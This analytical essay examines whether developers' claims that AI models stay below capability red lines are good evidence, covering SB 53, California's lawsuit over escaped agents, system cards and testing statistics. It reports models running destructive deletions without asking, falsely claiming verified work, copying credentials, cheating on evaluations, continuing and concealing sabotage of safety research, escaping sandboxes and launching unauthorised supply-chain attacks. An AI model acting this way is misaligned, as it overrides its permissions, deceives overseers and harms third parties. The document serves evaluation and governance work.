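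None of these studies tested a claim that an AI model was below a red line, so their percentages don't apply to such claims. A government agency approves drugs, whereas AI developers usually rate their own models, and many people will trust a company less. A name like "Critical" may also alarm readers who had never thought a chatbot could come near that level. But people probably still guess at the meaning of a safety status they don't understand, and a sentence of explanation can probably still change their decisions.

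Researchers could run an inexpensive experiment to test how people interpret compliance statements. One group would read OpenAI's statement that its models do not reach the Critical threshold. Another would read the same statement with a note that the tests give only a lower bound on the models' capabilities. Both groups would then estimate the chance that the model could carry out a serious attack. If their estimates hardly differed, critics of compliance claims would have less reason to worry.

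### California's law on safety claims

SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. They must also publish summaries of their risk assessments when they release new frontier models, and explain material changes to the framework. They may not make materially false or misleading statements about their compliance with the framework or about catastrophic risks from their models. The act exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances.

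Under this part of SB 53, the developer writes most of the rules it must follow, so complying mainly means keeping its own promises. A company with a weak framework can comply more easily than one with a demanding framework. Vague promises are also safer for the company, because it is hard to prove that a risk was not "sufficiently" minimised.

The first public dispute over California's new AI safety law was about the wording of a promise in OpenAI's framework. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking the framework when it released GPT-5.3-Codex in February. The group argued that the model's High rating in cybersecurity required safeguards against deception and sabotage of safety research, which OpenAI did not appear to have in place.

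OpenAI said it was confident it had complied with the law. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and pointed to the safety report for GPT-5.3-Codex, which limited the requirement to models that could also work independently for long periods. Its evidence that the model lacked this autonomy came from proxy tests and its own experts' judgement, and it acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure such autonomy.

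The Midas Project replied that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked autonomy, since an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks independently. It added that if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release. Calvin of Encode did not find the wording ambiguous.

This dispute mixes two questions. The first is what OpenAI had promised, which people can settle by reading the framework. The second is whether a model that "did not demonstrate" an ability in proxy tests lacks it, which depends on how good the tests were. OpenAI could be right about what it promised and still be too confident that the model lacks the ability.

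Nolan included both OpenAI's denial and its admission about the tests, so readers saw at least one important caveat. Fortune updated the article the day it appeared, changing the headline to make clear that OpenAI disputed the accusation and moving the denial higher up. California's Attorney General would not confirm or deny an investigation. Johnston of the Midas Project thought a violation would be especially embarrassing because the law only requires a company to adopt a plan of its choice, follow it and be honest about it.

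### The lawsuit against OpenAI

In November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in. The heading of the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws rather than SB 53. The complaint alleges that OpenAI misled users and the public about its safeguards by repeatedly assuring them that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in environments (sandboxes) secure enough to keep them from causing damage outside.

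The state alleges that these statements were misleading because OpenAI deliberately removed safeguards during experiments, broke its own internal policies, and ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, then refused to give investigators detailed information about all the incidents. The state still has to prove these allegations.

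California's unfair competition law is well suited to compliance claims because it can apply even to statements that are literally true. In *Day v. AT&T* (1998), a California appeals court explained that a true statement can be unlawful if its wording, or the omission of relevant information, is likely to mislead the public. For example, OpenAI monitored much of its internal work, but not the evaluations that led to the break-in. A general statement that it monitored its models could therefore have been true but misleading. A court would need to look at the exact statements and who relied on them.

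OpenAI responded that it had improved safety since the summer, according to *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public* (Wells, 2026, *Wall Street Journal*). The improvements matter for the state's request for an order against future harm, but they don't answer the accusation that OpenAI's earlier assurances were misleading.

The lawsuit's account of OpenAI's public assurances could be true even if the GPT-5.6 rating was correct, because OpenAI could have rated every model accurately and still misled people about how it tested them. A developer could also describe its testing honestly and be wrong about what a model can do.

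### The developers' case for publishing ratings

Developers can fairly answer much of this criticism by pointing out that critics usually find the caveats in the developers' own documents. In the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI gives more vivid examples of Sol's misbehavior than it had to. When Sol could not find three virtual machines it was supposed to delete, it ran a destructive clean-up on three others without asking, and later acknowledged that some work might have been lost. Sol also wrote in a research draft that it had computed and verified an equation when it knew it had not. In another case, it copied login credentials between machines without permission.

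The card also includes unfavorable results from an outside evaluator, AISI, which found that Sol attempted to cheat in 12% of samples in its hacking evaluations. On one impossible task, Sol ran code on an external service and set off a security alert at AISI. When AISI placed Sol in situations where sabotage of safety research was already under way, Sol actively continued the sabotage about 1% of the time, and in 76% of those cases it did not mention it to the user.

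Many developers publish few safety test results. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis counted 857 models released by nine leading Chinese companies since 2021. Researchers could match a published safety result to only 31 of these models, and only nine had one by the time of launch. The companies may have run other tests privately. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) found that three of the seven companies it assessed, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, reported substantive tests for dangerous abilities linked to large-scale risks.

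Thresholds probably contribute to this openness. A developer that promises stronger safeguards at a certain level has to test for that level and explain the result. The promise also gives outsiders something they can try to enforce, as the Midas Project did. If critics treat every published weakness as proof of bad faith, company lawyers will have a reason to recommend shorter cards. SB 53 limits how far a large developer can cut back on disclosure, but it leaves the company a lot of choice about detail.

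There is a strong case for publishing system cards, but a much weaker one for leaving the most important caveats out of their summaries. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer protection law, warned in its *Policy Statement on Deception* (1983) that accurate text in an advertisement may not correct a false headline, because reasonable people may read only the headline. System cards are more technical than advertisements and have more expert readers, but journalists and customers will still rely on the first page.

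OpenAI could remedy this in very little space. Its summary could have stated that Sol did not complete a Critical-level attack in OpenAI's tests, that better methods might reveal more ability, and that AISI had got around the hacking safeguards in every round. A note of about that length was enough to help Schwartz and Woloshin's participants make better choices.

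## When staying below a line is good evidence

A compliance claim is strong evidence when a system is so far below the line that even a large testing error would not matter. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimated that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at hacking tasks that take a human expert 16 minutes. Suppose a red line forbids models that can succeed 80% of the time at attacks that take an expert 40 hours. Sonnet 4.5 would be a factor of 150 below that line. AISI capped the amount of text the model could process, which understates its ability, but even if the estimate were ten times too low, the model would still be a factor of 15 below the line.

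Most disputed claims concern models much closer to the line, where the strength of the evidence depends on how the developer tested the model and what the rating covers.

### A known margin

A rating alone doesn't show how far below the line a model is. OpenAI rated GPT-5.2-Codex below High in cybersecurity because it did not operate consistently enough, then treated the next model, GPT-5.3-Codex, as High. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports that the older model scored 87% on OpenAI's test for consistency and the newer one scored 90%. The test had 34 challenges with three attempts at each, so the gap is about three successes in 102 attempts, which chance could easily produce.

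Testers can learn more about the margin by giving a model increasing amounts of computing time. When METR evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, it allowed up to 32 million tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes) per attempt and found only modest gains beyond five million. When scores level off, it suggests that the model is close to the highest score it can get with that test setup. AISI gave models up to 100 million tokens in its simulated network attacks, but thought that more tokens would probably improve the results. If scores are still rising, the true margin could be much smaller than it looks.

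### A known sensitivity

Evaluators are beginning to get the dangerous models they need to measure their tests' sensitivity. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated network with stronger security than AISI's earlier ones and no deliberately planted way in. Both Astra models, which OpenAI rates Critical, solved it in every completed run with safeguards off. GPT-5.6 Sol, which is rated High, never solved it.

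The test therefore classified all three models as OpenAI had. But a test with a sensitivity of only 22% would have a 5% chance of flagging both dangerous models. To show with 95% confidence that the sensitivity is at least 95%, AISI would need to test 59 dangerous models and flag every one. The two Astra models are also too closely related to count as fully separate trials.

Evaluators can also test their methods on models they have trained to hide an ability. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to hide an ability unless the prompt contained a password. They then tried to recover the ability without the password, and found that further training on a few good examples was often enough. An evaluator who can recover hidden abilities in most such models has some evidence that their methods can detect abilities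 a model has, although an ability that researchers hid on purpose may be easier to find than one that nobody has discovered.

### Independent testers

Outside reviewers can catch errors that a developer missed or had little incentive to find. METR (2026) reviewed part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, which argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Some of the evidence came from an internal survey about how the model was used. METR thought the sample was too small and the questions too coarse, and noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as negative.

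METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic based on the report's evidence alone. It accepted the conclusion because of later evidence, including its own evaluations and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any important field. METR's agreement is stronger evidence because it was prepared to reject the argument. Approval from a reviewer that approves every report has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it provides no evidence either way.

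METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* states that METR accepts no payment for this work, although developers provide access and computing credits. Refusing payment removes one conflict of interest, but METR still depends on developers for access to unreleased models.

### Criteria fixed before the test

Suppose a developer runs five tests, each of which catches 60% of models over the line, and decides afterwards which one counts. If their errors are independent, a model over the line will pass at least one test 92% of the time. It would pass one test chosen in advance only 40% of the time. Fixing the criteria in advance therefore makes a pass stronger evidence, even if the tests themselves don't improve.

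It also lets outsiders examine the rule for combining the results. OpenAI linked its three cybersecurity tests to three skills: finding advanced exploits, automating a whole attack, and operating consistently. It considered strong results on all three tests necessary for a High rating, because past attacks that caused severe harm had required all three skills. But if each test detects its skill in 90% of the models that have it, and one test's misses are independent of the others', only about 73% of the models with all three skills will do well on every test. OpenAI also considered other evidence, so the test results alone did not decide the rating. Still, an outsider who knows the rule can see that a single faulty test might keep a dangerous model below High.

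### Cover for internal models and groups

The Hugging Face break-in showed why rating only released models is not enough. Developers can also let outsiders examine their internal models. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI did this for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. They gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, and private information about how the companies used and monitored them.

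This kind of assessment can support a claim about a whole company, which a test of one product cannot. But an assessment that ended in March could not cover models that a developer built in June. METR held a second exercise from August to October. A developer that has not tested groups of agents should say clearly that the rating covers only agents working alone.

### How long a rating lasts

A margin in capability can be converted into time. If the ability of the best models doubles every *d* months, and today's best model scores *s* on a scale where the red line is at *t*, the expected time until a model crosses is

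*d* × log₂(*t* ÷ *s*)

The logarithm is the number of doublings that remain. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. Two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, did substantially better than either trend predicted, so the table includes a faster, hypothetical rate.

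| Best model's score, as a share of the red line | Doubling every 8 months | Every 4.7 months | Every 3 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 16 months | 9.4 months | 6 months |
| 50% | 8 months | 4.7 months | 3 months |
| 80% | 2.6 months | 1.5 months | 1 month |

A model halfway to the line would have had a margin of eight months under the November estimate and, with the same score, less than five under the February one.

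In cybersecurity, for example, OpenAI first treated a model as High on 5 February 2026 and first rated one Critical on 1 September, 208 days later. These dates are not quite comparable, because the February rating was a precaution. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex was High but could not rule it out. On 7 August, 183 days after that rating, OpenAI had the same kind of doubt about whether Astra was Critical.

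Either way, OpenAI went from one threshold to the next in six or seven months. If someone had looked up its latest rating on a random day in that 208-day period, there would have been a 43% chance that OpenAI would announce a Critical model within the next 90 days. A regulator that tested OpenAI's best model once a year could have missed the whole period between the thresholds. To be sure of two tests in that period, the minimum for seeing a trend, the regulator would have had to test at least once every 104 days.

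Even that testing schedule may be too slow, because a developer needs time to respond. If the shortest plausible margin is 104 days and stronger safeguards take 60 days to build, the next test should come within 44 days. These intervals come from one company in one area, and progress elsewhere may be slower.

A rating for a single model that doesn't change should last longer than a claim about a company's best model, but it also needs renewing. After first testing Mythos Preview, AISI received a newer version of the same model, which became the first to complete both of AISI's simulated network attacks. Tests also become outdated. According to Shanklin (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, GPT-6.2 Astra solved the Zero Energy test in five hours, and AISI had expected it to hold "for a lot longer".

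METR's report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max shows how a developer or evaluator can limit a claim to a set period. METR estimated the model's time horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes. It then projected how far the horizons of OpenAI's models could grow over the next six months, and got a worst case of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. The projection used a pessimistic growth rate and allowed for the possibility that OpenAI might already have had equally capable models internally for about two months. METR thought that models with horizons below 20 hours were unlikely to automate AI research or survive on their own outside human control, so it judged the risk from both to be low for that period.

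METR also listed what could make its forecast wrong. The forecast assumed no surprise breakthrough and relied on assurances from OpenAI that METR had not verified, including that nobody had artificially suppressed the relevant abilities. It is hard to tell whether the forecast held. In June, two months after the forecast's end date, METR's usual method gave an estimate of 11.3 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol, still under the worst case. But leaving out Sol's cheating attempts raised the estimate to 71 hours.

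### Early-warning levels

An early-warning level is a score below the red line at which the developer should start preparing. Where to set it depends on how long preparation takes and how fast ability grows. If a developer needs three months to prepare and ability doubles every 4.7 months, the warning should come at 64% of the red line, or at 50% if ability doubles every three months.

OpenAI's "canary thresholds" for cybersecurity work similarly. A model that meets all of them may still be below High, but OpenAI can no longer rule out that it has reached High. GPT-5.3-Codex met them all, so OpenAI applied the safeguards for High models without waiting for proof. In November 2025, OpenAI had reported that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was below High but that it expected models to cross the threshold "in the near future", and it repeated this forecast for GPT-5.2-Codex. The forecast proved right within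 three months. A rating with a forecast like this is much more useful than the rating alone.

Early warnings can fail if ability jumps between models. Sol failed every attempt at Zero Energy, while Astra solved it in every completed run, so a warning level based on the share of successful runs would have given no notice. Developers can reduce this problem by testing models during training and counting how many steps of an attack a model completes, since partial progress may appear before the first full success.

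### Does compliance show good engineering?

Russell hopes that demanding red lines will improve safety engineering. If the methods a developer needs to comply with one red line also reduce other risks, compliance is also evidence about those risks. The World Economic Forum article Russell co-wrote gives whole-system monitoring and rigorous testing as examples of such methods.

This argument works only if developers without good engineering usually fail to comply. Suppose that 30% of developers have good engineering, and that 90% of those comply. If 80% of the others also comply, perhaps by adding a simple filter, learning that a developer complies raises the chance that it has good engineering from 30% to only 33%. If 10% of the others comply, the chance rises to 79%.

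The argument applies better to red lines on behaviour than to those on capability. A weak model stays below a capability threshold without any safety engineering. OpenAI did much of its safety engineering when a model approached the threshold. Before releasing Astra, it isolated its training systems more strictly and added monitoring that can stop unauthorised actions by the model. Such monitoring could catch many kinds of misconduct besides hacking, so the threshold probably encouraged broader safety work, though the Hugging Face break-in was another strong reason for it.

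Staying below one red line is good evidence of safety only if the good engineering behind it also carries over to other risks. There is some evidence that a model's behaviours in different areas are linked. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws. The trained model gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20% of selected questions unrelated to code, while the original model gave none. When the examples included a legitimate reason for the flaws, such as a class on computer security, the effect disappeared. If bad conduct can spread from one area to others, good conduct may too, but the experiment did not test that.

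Evidence from benchmarks is less encouraging. *Safetywashing* (Ren et al., 2024) compared dozens of models' scores for general ability with their scores on safety benchmarks. Many of the safety scores rose with general ability, so a model can do well on several safety tests simply because it is more capable. On tests of knowledge useful for weapons, more capable models were less safe. Progress that improves a model's score for truthfulness may therefore also bring it closer to a red line on biological weapons.

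Safety may not even carry over between two similar tests. Astra behaved much better than Sol in OpenAI's honeypots, and in simulated office work it never tried to get around an automatic reviewer that had rejected one of its actions. But AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks more often than Sol or GPT-5.5 in simulated hacking evaluations. In a supply-chain attack, the attacker reaches a target through software or services that the target relies on.

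Both tests ran without the safeguards that would normally block hacking, and both looked for attacks on targets outside the assigned task. Astra may have learned to behave well mainly in situations like the ones OpenAI tested. It may also have treated AISI's scenarios as unreal because another language model simulated them. Whatever the reason, OpenAI's result did not predict AISI's, so it would be a poor guide to how Astra behaves in an unrelated area. Russell could fairly reply that current models are not built to his standard, and that nobody has yet tested his argument on a system that is.

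### What proponents ask for

Proponents of red lines generally don't want people to accept compliance claims on trust. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an article on the OECD.AI website that summarises a three-part series, proposes that policymakers start by defining each red line. They would describe clearly acceptable and clearly unacceptable behaviour, then use case studies to narrow the grey area between them. Self-replication is fairly easy to define this way. Power-seeking is harder. The article suggests defining it as an action that leaves a system with "substantially greater capability to achieve goals in future". That definition might cover renting extra servers at a user's request, so it would need more case studies.

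Once the line is clearly defined, the developer would have to show in advance that its system will not cross it. The article concedes that developers of many current language models "probably" cannot show this, because they don't understand the models' inner workings well enough and the models learn partly by imitating people, who sometimes do the forbidden things. By the proponents' own standard, few current claims about behaviour would count as strong evidence, though claims that a weak model lacks an ability are easier to support.

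The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* summarises a closed discussion among 76 experts from 16 countries at the Athens Roundtable, held in London in December 2025. Many feared that red lines would be purely symbolic without technical means of verification. There was strong consensus on mandatory testing before release by evaluators fully independent of the industry. The experts also discussed monitoring after release and restrictions that apply automatically when a system reaches a set level of capability.

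The participants also supported cryptographic commitments, which would make it hard for a developer to change its account later. In a simple version, the developer runs a document containing its test criteria through a mathematical function that produces a short code, and publishes the code before testing. Anyone who later sees the document can run the same function and compare the codes, which will not match if the developer has changed even one word. A match shows that the criteria are the original ones, but not that they were good.

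Under one proposal from Athens, governments would set the acceptable level of risk and license private verifiers to check whether developers meet it. A developer that failed could lose its licence to operate. Competition among verifiers could favour lenient ones, as critics of Anthropic's draft bill warned. A government could counter this by sending verifiers test models with hidden dangerous abilities and withdrawing the licence of any verifier that misses too many. These tests would also produce the missing figures on sensitivity.

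The World Economic Forum article adds registration and certification before release, continuous monitoring afterwards, and automatic shutdown if monitoring detects a violation. It calls formal proof the "gold standard" but accepts other kinds of evidence. It also recommends built-in safeguards in case the developer's safety argument is wrong.

### One claim, written twice

OpenAI's July rating of GPT-5.6 Sol could be written as a bare assertion:

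> GPT-5.6 Sol does not reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity.

A fuller version could use facts from OpenAI's system card and from what the company knew about its other systems. Only the expiry date and the promise to retest are invented here:

> On 9 July 2026, OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Sol High in cybersecurity, one level below Critical. A Critical model could attack well-defended systems without human help. Sol spent days looking for flaws in web browsers and other well-defended software. It sometimes gained partial control of a program but never completed a working attack. The margin may be small, because Sol reached step 21 of 23 in three of ten attempts on a simulated network with extra defences. More computing time or better tools could reveal more ability, and nobody has measured how often these tests would catch a Critical model. OpenAI wrote the threshold and decided the rating,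 while AISI and Irregular ran their own tests. AISI found ways around the hacking safeguards in every round of its testing. The rating does not cover groups of agents that share discoveries, or an unreleased research model of similar scale. In late May, OpenAI staff saw agents send unauthorised messages and reach the internet. This rating expires on 8 August 2026, and OpenAI will retest Sol sooner if it changes the model or gives it better tools.

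Readers of the longer version would have known that the rating did not cover a group of agents like the one that broke into Hugging Face.
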